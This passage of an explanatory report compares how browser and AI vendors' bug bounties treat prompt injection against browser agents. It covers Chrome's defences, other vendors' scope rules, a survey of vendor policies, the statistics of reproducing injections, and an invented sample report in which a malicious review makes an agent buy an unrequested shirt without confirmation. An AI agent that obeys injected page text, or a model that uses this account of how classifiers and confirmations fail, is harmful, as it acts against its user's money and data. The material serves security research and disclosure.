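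The first version of the gating that Chrome shipped was simpler and did not track the read-only set. A researcher who showed that the agent had read an unrelated site, or an advert in a frame from an outside origin, might therefore have shown only that Chrome had not yet built that protection. Before claiming a breach, the researcher would need to know which version Chrome was running.

Some of Chrome's confirmations are firmer than others. The agent must ask the user before it navigates to certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and Chrome enforces this with a fixed list. It must also ask before Chrome signs in to a site with Google's password manager. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent will try to pause. He compares this to Chrome's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy Google is still improving.

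The injection classifier is the clearest guardrail. It runs alongside the planner and blocks actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker acknowledges that it "cannot flag everything".

Sorted by these descriptions, possible findings look like this:

| Defence | Evidence that a boundary failed | Evidence that only a guardrail failed |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | Raw page text reaches the critic | The critic approves an action that the user did not want |
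| Agent Origin Sets | The agent types on an origin outside the permitted set | The gating function permits an origin that the task does not need |
| Confirmation for sensitive sites | The agent opens a listed bank's site without asking | A small bank is missing from the list |
| Confirmation for sign-in | Chrome signs in with a stored password without asking | None that Parker describes |
| Confirmation for purchases | None that Parker describes | The agent pays without pausing |
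| Injection classifier | None that Parker describes | The classifier misses a malicious review |

The missing bank resembles a malicious site missing from Safe Browsing's list, which Chromium does not treat as a security bug.

In the purchase row, this sorting does not match the rewards, because Google lists unconfirmed rogue actions as breaches even when the failed defence relied on a model. A missed detection by the classifier does not count as a breach on its own.

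Google also tests these defences internally. Its automated systems generate malicious sites designed to derail the agent, starting from attacks that security researchers wrote and using language models to produce more. Google gives priority to attacks that could spread widely, for example through social media posts or adverts, and to those that could cause lasting harm, such as by making payments or leaking credentials. It tracks the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, to see whether changes make the agent safer. This is a sensible way to measure a guardrail, but any successful attack on a boundary would be a bug.

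### The cuts and increases of 2026

On 30 April 2026, Google overhauled the Chrome VRP. The base reward for a memory bug became $500, with multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit it, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. A year earlier, a basic report of memory corruption could earn up to $7,000 if the bug was in the process that displays web pages, and up to $25,000 if it was outside the sandbox. Some researchers complained that certain rewards had fallen to a tenth of what they were.

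In response to the surge in AI-assisted reports, Google began to favour short reports with a working reproducer over long write-ups, and it withdrew bonuses for exploitation techniques that AI had made almost routine. It kept the bonus of up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits against Chrome but limited it to four awards. By 16 October it had made all four, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). Google expected its total payments for 2026 to rise even though individual reports might earn less.

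The lower amounts soon appeared in Chrome's release notes. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from September, lists $2,500 to one researcher for a critical memory bug in WebGL, Chrome's system for 3D graphics, and $500 to another for a high-severity bug in Chrome's PDF software. Google itself had found three of the first five critical bugs listed, which helps to explain why it had become less willing to pay outsiders for similar ones.

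*Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes October's fourfold increase in the base reward as a partial reversal. Help Net Security noted that Google applied the new amounts to reports submitted after 30 April that were still awaiting a decision.

Google offered up to $20,000 for a breach of Chrome's agent in December 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether that offer still stands. SecurityWeek's account of the April overhaul does not mention the agent reward, and neither do Help Net Security's and OKDIARIO's accounts of the October changes. The figures they report mostly concern memory bugs, so the agent reward may be unchanged. However, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google said in April that it was reducing "some of our reward amounts and bonuses across Android and Chrome" and referred researchers to its rules pages for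 the new values. Those reductions could include the agent reward.

The agent reward, the AI VRP's top base reward and the Chrome VRP's new maximum for memory bugs and sandbox escapes are all $20,000, so they are easy to confuse. An agent that buys a shirt has not escaped the sandbox in the Chrome VRP's sense, because it used an ability the browser gave it.

Even if Google has removed the agent category, an agent finding could still earn a reward. Chromium says it rewards types of bug its rules do not list, and bases the amount on the potential harm and the quality of the report. The flat $2,000 for medium-severity bugs might also apply if the report provides a fix or leads to one. A researcher who finds a gap in the origin check could probably meet that condition. Meeting it would be much harder for an injection that only gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions, because the developers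 may have no specific line of code to change.

### Where to send a report

Google's programmes divide the work by product and by type of flaw. The examples below are invented:

| Programme | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome VRP | Security flaws in the browser, including its agent | A page makes the agent type on a site outside its permitted set |
| AI VRP | Flaws in Google's AI products in which interaction with the model is essential | An email makes Gemini send the user's inbox to an attacker |
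| Google and Alphabet VRP | Security flaws in web services that handle reasonably sensitive data | A faulty permission check shows one user another user's saved chats |
| Abuse VRP | Features that people can misuse at scale, apart from AI findings | Fake reviews change a listing's score on Google Maps |

The division between browser bugs and server bugs predates these AI features. The Chrome VRP's rules of March 2025 already sent bugs in server-side services to the main Google programme, which covers services that Google and its sister companies own. Google typically pays nothing for flaws in applications that Google Cloud customers host on its domains, so a flaw in a shop's own chatbot would not usually earn a reward just because the chatbot ran on Google's cloud.

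Gemini in Chrome is the hardest product to assign to a programme, because it combines a browser feature with a Google AI model. Parker's offer names Chrome's agentic features, so the Chrome VRP is the natural choice when an injection makes the agent act. The AI VRP may look more attractive, since its bonuses can raise a reward to $30,000 and Parker mentions no bonuses for the agent. Reporters can use the location of the fix as a practical guide. A hole in the origin check needs a new version of Chrome, so it fits the Chrome VRP, whereas a flaw that also affects Gemini outside the browser is more likely to belong to the AI VRP.

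The FAQ is out of date on where to send reports. It points to the old bug tracker, and its entry on system prompts and backend services still directs researchers to the Abuse VRP or the Google VRP, depending on severity. Chromium wrote that entry before Google opened the AI VRP and had not changed it by 30 August 2026. The AI VRP is now the better destination for such a finding when interaction with the model is integral to it.

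The choice of programme can also affect what other researchers learn. Chrome makes most of its reports public, but the Google and Alphabet VRP's new disclosure policy covers only reports that earn larger rewards. Google also excludes reports from special events that may involve unreleased products, so an event like the one in Tokyo could produce dozens of AI findings without any becoming public.

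## What other vendors' policies accept and exclude

Microsoft, like Google, splits reports about its browser between programmes. It builds Edge on Chromium and runs an Edge bounty for flaws that do not also affect Chrome. In October 2025, Microsoft added a note that AI flaws in Copilot Mode, which builds the Copilot assistant into Edge, may qualify for its Copilot bounty instead.

The Edge bounty rejects any flaw that also works in Chrome, so the choice of programme matters. That rule is sensible for faults in Chromium's code, which Google can fix for both browsers, but it would be a poor rule for prompt injection because the text of a malicious review might mislead both Copilot and Gemini. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers Copilot Mode in Edge on Windows, has no such condition. It does exclude injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker".

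### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft rates these reports with a severity table for AI flaws, the subject of Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Andrew Paverd of Microsoft explained the approach in The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024). The rating depends on what an attacker can do through the injection, and especially on whether it can harm other users. In the November 2024 version of the table, Microsoft rated prompt injection as follows:

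| What the injection lets an attacker do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, with no user interaction | Critical |
| Do the same, but only after one or more clicks by the user | Important |
| Influence the model's output | Content-related issue |

Microsoft has since changed the table. In September 2025, it removed a reward for attacks on a model's training from the Copilot bounty to match the table. It may also have revised the ratings for injection.

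The false summary on the shopping page would be a content-related issue. A researcher can report it through Microsoft's portal as "AI derived harm", but such reports typically earn no bounty. Microsoft would rate the leaked email address and the second shirt at least Important, because the attacker took the shopper's data in the first case and acted as her in the second.

Whether they rate Critical depends on what Microsoft counts as user interaction. The shopper had to open the page and ask the agent for help. If that request counts, hardly any injection into a browser agent could be Critical, because the agent acts only after a user gives it a task. Microsoft describes the requirement as "zero click", which suggests that it counts only the clicks an attack needs after the user has started the task.

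On that reading of the table, Microsoft would rate a flaw Important if it leaks private text only when the user clicks a link in the assistant's answer. Chromium leaves this case open.

Microsoft is stricter about leaked system prompts than Google was in 2023. It puts them out of scope even if they contain sensitive information, but it rates extracting another user's confidential input as Important.

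Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays its top award of $30,000 only for conventional flaws such as code injection. Microsoft classes prompt injection as "inference manipulation", meaning attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. These earn at most $8,000 if rated Critical and $4,000 if rated Important, the same as cross-site scripting. An ordinary information disclosure can earn $12,000. Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher whose injection leaks data has reason to argue that it counts as information disclosure. Microsoft does not say whether it would accept this argument.

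Two exclusions in Microsoft's Copilot bounty could rule out a valid report. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for types of flaw against which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Prompt injection could easily be one of them, and a researcher cannot check in advance. Microsoft also refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But when Copilot follows instructions on a malicious page, an outsider can rarely tell whether the model was too vulnerable to injection or Microsoft's software let it do too much. It is safer to describe what Copilot did to the user, because Microsoft controls that part. A report that falls outside the Copilot bounty may still earn an award under Microsoft's standard policy. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* describes how the company has extended its bounties to products that had none.

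### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI, which makes the Atlas browser, pays for reports of prompt injection without classing it as a security vulnerability. These reports fall under its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026 alongside the existing Security Bug Bounty and covers serious risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026).

The new programme covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent. The agent must take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information, and the attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement lists "Browser" among the affected products, and SecurityWeek's description of the rules names Atlas. The leaked email address and the second shirt would both fit these criteria, but the false summary would not. OpenAI might still dispute how sensitive an email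 address is.

Under this arrangement, researchers don't have to argue that their finding is a "vulnerability", but the reward is lower. The Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, for severe, consistently reproducible issues reported with clear recommended fixes. The security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to the news site DIGIT.

OpenAI's staff may move a report from one programme to the other. Flaws that give someone access "beyond authorized permissions" go to the security bounty, which may explain why injection is not there already. A hijacked agent usually does only what its user is allowed to do, such as reading her mail or spending her money, but does it for an attacker. If the injection also let the agent reach something the user could not, the researcher would have a good case for the security bounty's larger reward.

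OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent performing "some potentially harmful action" outside its listed categories, provided the harm is plausible and material. The wording doesn't require an attacker, so an agent that misread an order form and bought two plane tickets could qualify, though buying two T-shirts would probably be too trivial. Google would most likely want the same kind of mistake in Chrome reported through the feedback buttons.

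OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. It does run private campaigns for certain kinds, such as those that draw out dangerous biological information, and researchers must apply to join.

### Policies that do not mention prompt injection

Anthropic's browser product, Claude for Chrome, is an extension that lets its model navigate sites and fill in forms. The company runs its bounty on the bounty platform HackerOne, and has closed an older disclosure programme and sent its reporters there. Its policy of 7 May 2026 limits the bounty to Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Issues with "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, are out of scope and go to a separate email address.

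The policy does not mention prompt injection or the Chrome extension, so a researcher who makes Claude buy the second shirt has to work out whether the purchase is an issue with the model's responses or a flaw in the product. The exclusion lists things a model might write, not purchases, but the agent made the purchase because of how the model responded to a page.

Under its rules for Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic considers it a vulnerability if someone can get around the prompt that asks permission to run a command. It welcomes reports of such bypasses but warns that many will be duplicates while it works on a general fix. If a user has turned on automatic acceptance of file edits and other software then runs an edited file, however, Anthropic holds the user responsible. By the same reasoning, a browser injection that gets past a required confirmation would qualify, but one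 that succeeds because the user had turned confirmations off would not. Anthropic has not said that it applies this reasoning to the extension.

Anthropic has accepted at least one flaw in its Claude Chrome extension through HackerOne, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. The flaw let an attacker send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them, and Anthropic fixed it by tightening the list of origins the extension trusts. Because the fault was in code, the case does not show how Anthropic would treat a report in which a page's text alone misleads the model.

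Timing can also affect the reward. For the first month after release, Anthropic treats research previews and beta products as "non-core", a label it also uses for less important targets. Vendors often release browser agents as previews, so the researchers who test them earliest may earn less. Brave, by contrast, pays double its usual rewards for valid, in-scope security issues in its AI browsing feature while the feature is in early testing.

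Brave's scope is harder to establish. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh survey of AI vendors' policies, quotes Brave as ruling out "AI misuse" and "issues with models". That wording dates from August 2025 or earlier, and Brave may have changed it for the new feature. Brave could also keep these exclusions and still offer the double reward if it distinguishes its browser from the model inside it. It says AI browsing has restrictions built into the browser, with "reasoning-based defenses as an additional guardrail", and warns testers that these do not eliminate prompt injection. Under that distinction, an attack that breaks a built-in restriction would earn the double reward, but one that only fools the model would not.

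Brave's usual rewards start low. A copy of its policy on FireBounty, a directory of bug bounty policies, lists a special $50 reward for publicly known flaws in another browser that also work in Brave. Brave generally refers reports of flaws in Chromium itself to the Chromium project.

The Browser Company, which also makes Chromium-based browsers, explicitly excludes prompt injection in its HackerOne policy for Arc unless the injection does demonstrable and specific harm to a user. This is similar to the further-harm test in Chromium's FAQ, but it also requires the harm to be specific. The Browser Company may also reward a bug that the maintainer of the underlying code has declined to fix, if the company disagrees with that decision.

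### Perplexity, Opera and Mozilla

A search found no published rule on prompt injection in Perplexity's Comet, one of the first browsers built around an agent. Perplexity's *Where do I report security issues?*, a help text from an unofficial copy of its help site, directs researchers to a Security Center or a vulnerability disclosure programme. Disclosure programmes usually accept reports without paying for them. The help text's heading also includes a question about whether there is a bug bounty, but the text does not answer it. However, PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications describing "a pretty robust bounty program". The AI Agent Index's *Comet* records that a bounty or disclosure programme exists but does not give its terms.

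Perplexity evidently applies some limit, because a researcher writing in AI Village's *Hacking AI Browsers* had one finding marked out of scope. He does not say which rule it failed. Opera takes reports through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and according to Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, it initially closed a report of an injection in its Neon browser as "Not Applicable". That label alone does not show whether Opera excluded injection in general or misjudged this report.

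Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bounty for generative AI that is separate from the Firefox bounty and accepts reports on any vendor's system. 0DIN's *Program Scope* distinguishes actions from output more clearly than any of the browser policies. For AI applications, 0DIN accepts prompt injection that causes unauthorised actions, and the researcher must show that the injection can read, write or execute something through the application. Findings that affect only the model's output belong in a separate category for models. 0DIN pays for those too, which makes it one of the few programs where a jailbreak can earn a bounty.

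0DIN's rules do not determine how Mozilla would treat an injection in Firefox's own AI features. Researchers can also report to 0DIN when a browser's vendor has no clear policy, though the report may take longer than a direct one to reach the people who can fix the browser.

### The policies side by side

| Vendor and product | Accepts | Excludes | Where to send it | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
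| Microsoft: Edge with Copilot Mode | Injection that takes another user's data or acts as that user | Injection that affects only the attacker, changes to output, leaked system prompts | Copilot bounty, through Microsoft's researcher portal | $8,000 for inference manipulation; $30,000 for the whole programme |
| OpenAI: Atlas | Third-party text that reliably makes the agent do harm or leak sensitive data | Jailbreaks, policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | Safety Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd | $7,500; $100,000 in the separate security bounty |
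| Anthropic: Claude for Chrome | Flaws in infrastructure and code; injection not mentioned | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | HackerOne; a separate email address for model issues | No maximum in the policy |
| Perplexity: Comet | No published rule found | No published rule found | Security Center or disclosure programme | No figure found |
| Mozilla: 0DIN, for any vendor's AI | Injection that causes unauthorised actions | Output-only findings, which go to the category for models | 0DIN | $15,000 overall; $5,000 for reading data |
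| Brave: AI browsing | Valid security issues in the feature | "AI misuse" and "issues with models", as of August 2025 | HackerOne | Double the usual rate during early testing; no maximum found |
| Opera: Neon | Unclear | Unclear | Bugcrowd | Unclear |

The vendors that describe injection in detail would judge most of the shopping page example the same way. Microsoft and OpenAI would both reject a report of the false summary, and both could pay a bounty for a report of the second shirt. The vendors differ more on how much they pay. Google's maximum for Chrome's agent was $20,000, more than twice the most that Microsoft or OpenAI pays for an injection. A report of a single unwanted T-shirt would earn far less than any of these maximums.

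Even a clear policy helps only researchers who find it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, including those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and 0DIN, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Scope was often unclear even after careful reading, and several OpenAI channels could cover the same kind of problem.

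Longpre and colleagues also found that most forms collect little more than the model's name. Developers told them that they also need the version and how the user accessed the model. This is a serious gap for browser agents. The same model may run in a vendor's own browser, in an extension and in a rival's product, each with different limits on what it can do, so an injection that triggers a purchase in one could have no effect in another.

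### A survey of 264 AI vendors

For the Edinburgh survey, Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. After merging duplicate entries, they had 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in standard security files, on bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 documents.

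Of the 264 vendors, 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The group divided the relevant passages into 422 units, each expressing one idea, and wrote a codebook for labelling them. Two of the authors independently labelled a random 100 units. To measure how well they agreed, the group used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of units that both coders labelled the same way, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two coders' kappa was 0.816, so if they would have agreed on 20% of the units by chance, they actually agreed on about 85%. The labels are therefore fairly dependable, although the first author coded the remaining 322 units alone.

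The sample is not well suited to questions about browsers. It includes Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave as AI vendors rather than browser vendors, and the results do not separate rules for browsers from rules for chatbots or programming tools. The policy data also end in August 2025, before Chromium added its AI section, Microsoft added Copilot Mode to its bounty and OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty.

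The survey also covers vendors' published policies rather than their decisions on reports. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. A policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence that the vendor would reject a report of one.

Only 18% of the vendors surveyed mentioned AI risks, though companies that provide models were far more likely than others to address AI, at 48%. The survey found no disclosure channel for 36% of vendors, while about 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% accepted reports without paying. Seven vendors refused AI reports outright, including the bank Nubank, which described its exclusion of applications based on language models as temporary.

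Where policies did name a kind of AI flaw, Piao and colleagues counted how often they put it in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws described by their effect on a system, such as access to data, and least willing to accept complaints about what a model writes. Prompt injection can lead to either. An injection that exposes another customer's files is also a data access flaw, and no policy excluded those. So despite the four exclusions, these vendors might still accept an injection that did real damage.

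Prompt injection came up 14 times in a sample of 264 vendors, so most companies had no written position on it. With counts this small, a few revised policies could change the balance between accepting and excluding it.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaws it covered. Microsoft's and OpenAI's current maximum rewards for prompt injection are consistent with that last finding.

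The survey's history of the policies is less reliable for the early years than for the later ones. Piao and colleagues say the software company Asana accepted prompt injection in 2020, giving March in one place and June in another. Both dates look doubtful, because the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022. Seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Vendors usually decided what was in scope before they set rewards or defined types of flaw.

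### Why vendors exclude AI findings

Eight vendors excluded bugs for lack of demonstrable impact, the most common reason given. Asana, for example, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". A researcher can address this by showing what happened to the victim. Of the nine vendors that most actively encouraged AI reports, five would accept otherwise excluded bugs if the harm was demonstrable.

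Seven vendors wrote that the supposed attack was expected model behaviour. That answer is reasonable for a complaint about the false summary but weak for one about the second shirt, because no vendor intends its agent to follow instructions in a customer review.

Another five vendors, including Meta, objected that the results could not be reproduced, which is a real difficulty with language models. Four vendors considered the risk low. GitHub, for instance, accepted it as a trade-off between security and usability. That may be fair for a tool that only suggests text, but it would be harder to defend for an agent signed in to a user's bank.

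Only two vendors argued that AI flaws cannot be patched, although this objection applies most directly to prompt injection. One was OpenAI, which wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and so did not suit a bug bounty. Seven months after the survey's data ended, OpenAI began paying for reports of third-party injections against its agents. It kept part of its objection for flaws outside the Safety Bug Bounty's listed categories, which are eligible only if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Third-party injections do not have to meet that condition.

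## What proof a report must show

A good injection report has to show that the attack worked and roughly how often it works, because a page that misleads a browser agent may succeed on one visit and fail on the next four. Five vendors in the Edinburgh survey objected to irreproducible AI findings for this reason. Browser crashes are usually easier to reproduce, so a test page and a list of steps are often enough proof for a triager. Chrome's published instructions deal almost entirely with showing that the attack worked.

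### What Chrome asks for

For reports of harmful actions or script in an AI panel, Chromium asks researchers to record the attack from a fresh session and upload every file they used. If the report involves a Gemini session, Chromium would also like a shared copy of that session and the model version. It describes these two items as helpful to the team, so a report without them may still be valid.

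The session has to be fresh because Chrome treats whatever the user enters as trusted. Otherwise, a researcher could tell the assistant to obey any instructions it finds in reviews, then start recording and produce a video that looks exactly like an indirect injection. In a new session, the page is the most likely source of the instruction. Chromium doesn't define "fresh", and an assistant that saves facts between conversations could bring old material into a new one, so a new test account is safer than a new chat.

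The files let the triager repeat the attack and read the model's input, including frames and text too small to see in a video. For all bounty reports, Chromium requires researchers to attach each file separately, keep the test page as small as possible and make it run locally if they can. They may not link to a live website instead.

Two of these rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. Researchers shorten a crash test to make the cause easier to find. Shortening a malicious page also changes the model's input, which may change the attack's success rate, so the researcher should measure the rate again on the shortened page. Running the attack locally can also break it. Chrome lets its agent write only known public web addresses, so a leak that relies on an address the agent writes might fail against a server on the researcher's own machine. In that case, she can attach the files and explain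 why the attack needs a public server.

A shared session gives the triager a record of the conversation that is harder to stage than a video. For its Copilot bounty, Microsoft similarly asks for a conversation ID, which researchers get by typing "/id" in the chat. In a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran for a month in early 2026, Microsoft also asked researchers to describe how they expected the system to behave. Chrome researchers would do well to include this description too. A sentence such as "Chrome should have asked before paying" identifies the protection that failed, which a video of a purchase does not do by itself.

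These records can expose the researcher's own email or orders, and Chromium makes most reports public after the fix. Using a test account also keeps this personal data out of the report.

The report should include the model version because Chrome's version number identifies only the browser's code. The model may run on Google's servers, where Google can replace it without updating the browser. The report should also give the date and time of each run, since Google could change a filter without changing either version number.

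### Short reports and AI-written reports

AI tools have made long reports easy to write. Google says in its post on disclosure that it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long. It stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 because most automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

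Chromium allows researchers to use AI, but before submitting an AI-generated report, they must confirm for themselves that the issue falls within Chrome's threat model and that an attacker can reach it in Chrome. They can do this by building a demonstration, recording the bug, debugging it or producing a trace from ASAN, a tool that detects memory errors. Prompt injection doesn't corrupt memory, so an ASAN trace won't help, and in practice researchers need a working demonstration page and a recording. Chromium treats repeated low-quality AI reports as spam and has banned accounts for them.

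Most AI-written injection reports would probably fail at the threat-model check. A chatbot asked to find flaws in Chrome's assistant can easily produce a fluent report about a jailbreak or a distorted summary, and Chromium rejects both. The chatbot can also invent test results.

Since April 2026, Google has wanted Chrome reports to contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", according to its announcement, quoted by Security Affairs. Google says its own tools can now explain a bug and suggest a fix. This makes sense for a memory bug. Google's triage system runs the reproducer and attaches a stack trace, which lists the functions the program was running when it failed, so the researcher's explanation adds little.

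An injection leaves no trace of why the model obeyed the page. Google does not describe how its triage system replays attacks on AI features, or how many times it tries each one. If it tries only once, it will miss many genuine attacks. The number of attempts and successes should therefore count as a necessary artifact, which adds only a few lines to a report.

Collecting those numbers is slow because Chromium tells researchers not to run Chrome in a test harness or through the protocol that lets another program control it. A script would otherwise be the obvious way to repeat an attack thirty times. The safest course is to give steps that work by hand and to state which runs, if any, used a script.

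Only the first actionable report can earn a reward, so researchers also have a reason to file quickly. Chromium lets them send a working exploit later, normally within six weeks, and considers evidence that a bug is reliable if it arrives before the fix. A researcher can file with one recording and the results of a few attempts, then add a longer test while the team investigates.

### Why a crash repeats and an injection may not

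In a personal blog post, *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, Pan (2026) attributes the difficulty to bounty rules written for products whose specified behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. This is broadly right, but browsers have always had some unreliable bugs. A race condition, for example, appears only when two parts of the program happen to run in a particular order. Chromium lets researchers demonstrate such bugs by adding a pause to the code to simulate the race, or by running the test page in a loop until the bug appears. An outside researcher has no comparable way to control a model on Google's servers.

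Much of the variation comes from sampling. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent that reads a malicious review might therefore plan to buy the second shirt on one run in five, even though the page, the request and the model are the same each time. Attacks with more steps fail more often because the agent can deviate at any step. If an attack needs five steps and the agent takes each one 80% of the time, the attack succeeds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

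Model updates can also stop an attack from working before Google tests it, even if the browser hasn't changed. Google can test a crash on the exact version of Chrome the researcher used, but an old copy of Chrome that relies on a server model will normally connect to whichever model is running that day.

Filters on the server can change in the same way. For example, Google may use the results of its automated attack tests to update Chrome's injection classifier, which could block an attack between the report and the replay. The filter may also stop only some attempts. According to 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections*, Google's layered defences are meant to make harm "difficult and costly" for attackers, rather than impossible. An attack still works if a filter blocks half of all attempts, although its success rate is halved.

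The researcher's setup may differ from the triager's. The researcher's assistant may have saved a brand preference from earlier sessions, or she may have her webmail open in another tab. Google also releases some features to only a fraction of users at first, so two people with the same version of Chrome may not have the same agent.

### What a failed replay shows

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

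*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

At *p* = 0.2, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. A triager who replays a genuine attack five times would still see nothing about one time in three. Rarer attacks are much harder to confirm:

| True success rate | Chance of seeing it in 5 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
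| 1% | 5% | 299 |

The same formula shows what a run of failures can rule out. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If an attack fails in all twenty replays, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%, so an attack that works on one visit in eight could still fail all twenty. The bound is 45% after five failures and 95% after one.

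Suppose a triager thinks a report is equally likely to be false or to describe a real attack with a 20% success rate. After one failed replay, the chance that it is real falls only from 50% to 44%. After five failures, it is still 25%. Closing such reports at that point would reject one real attack for every three false reports.

A recording has the opposite weakness, since it proves that an attack can work but gives little evidence of how often. A researcher who tries an attack with a 1% success rate 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a video of that success could look identical to a video of an attack that works every time. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because people naturally record the attempt that worked.

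An attack that rarely works can still do a lot of harm. If 100,000 agent sessions encounter an attack that works 1% of the time, it will succeed about 1,000 times. A triager who tried the same attack 20 times would have an 82% chance of never seeing it work. An attacker who can post the text on a popular shopping site doesn't need a reliable attack. One who wants to rob a particular person has fewer chances, so the success rate matters more. The reporter should therefore explain where an attacker could place the text and who would come across it.

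These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, which may not be true. For example, if an attack always works on the half of accounts with a new version of the agent and never works on the others, its overall success rate is 50%, but a triager with the old version would never see it succeed. Twenty failures on one account are therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies. The researcher and the triager should spread their attempts over several accounts and, if possible, several days.

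### Success rates that vendors require

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a third-party injection to work at least half the time. Chromium and Microsoft both want reproducible reports, but neither gives a minimum success rate in its instructions for AI findings. Microsoft requires the attack to work on the latest, fully patched version of the product, and it pays ten times as much for a complete report as for an incomplete one.

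OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many attempts the researcher must make, who counts them or when. This could decide the outcome for attacks near the 50% threshold. An attack that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts, so an eligible report could fail by bad luck. An attack that works only 30% of the time could also pass, since it has a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten. A researcher would need 15 successes in 20 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above half. OpenAI may not expect this much rigour, but anyone whose attack works close to 50% of the time has good reason to run more than ten attempts.

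The threshold makes triage easy, because five replays will confirm a qualifying attack at least 97% of the time. But it is a poor measure of danger, since an attack that works 20% of the time would be ineligible even though it would succeed about 20,000 times in 100,000 sessions. OpenAI's broader category for harmful agent actions sets no rate, but it covers only actions "not listed above", and third-party injection is listed above it. A researcher may therefore be unable to use that category to avoid the threshold.

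OpenAI has used a stricter test for jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the top prize for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. A prompt with an independent 93% chance of working on each question would have about even odds of succeeding on all ten in one pass. This standard suits a contest to find one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards in general. A browser attacker needs only one harmful action, so applying the same standard to injections would exclude most of the attacks that matter.

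### A model report

The following invented report describes the case of the second shirt from the shopping example. The researcher tested it on a copy of the shop that she built herself. The checkout has to look real because Chrome's agent might not pause before paying if it doesn't recognise the step as a purchase.

| Item | What the researcher writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agent bought a second shirt that the user had not asked for, and Chrome did not ask her to confirm |
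| Attacker | Anyone with an account at the shop, who can post a review |
| User's part | Opens the product page and asks the agent to buy one shirt |
| Expected behaviour | The agent buys one shirt, after asking the user to confirm |
| Versions | Chrome version and channel, operating system, model version, date and time of each run |
| Attempts | 30, each in a fresh session, spread over three test accounts and two days |
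| Successes | 12 unconfirmed purchases of a second shirt; in another 5 runs, the agent added the shirt but asked before paying |
| Control | 30 runs with an ordinary review of the same length in place of the malicious one: no second shirts, and Chrome asked before paying in 29 |
| Attachments | The page and its server script, one uncut recording of a success, the shared session and a log of all 60 runs |

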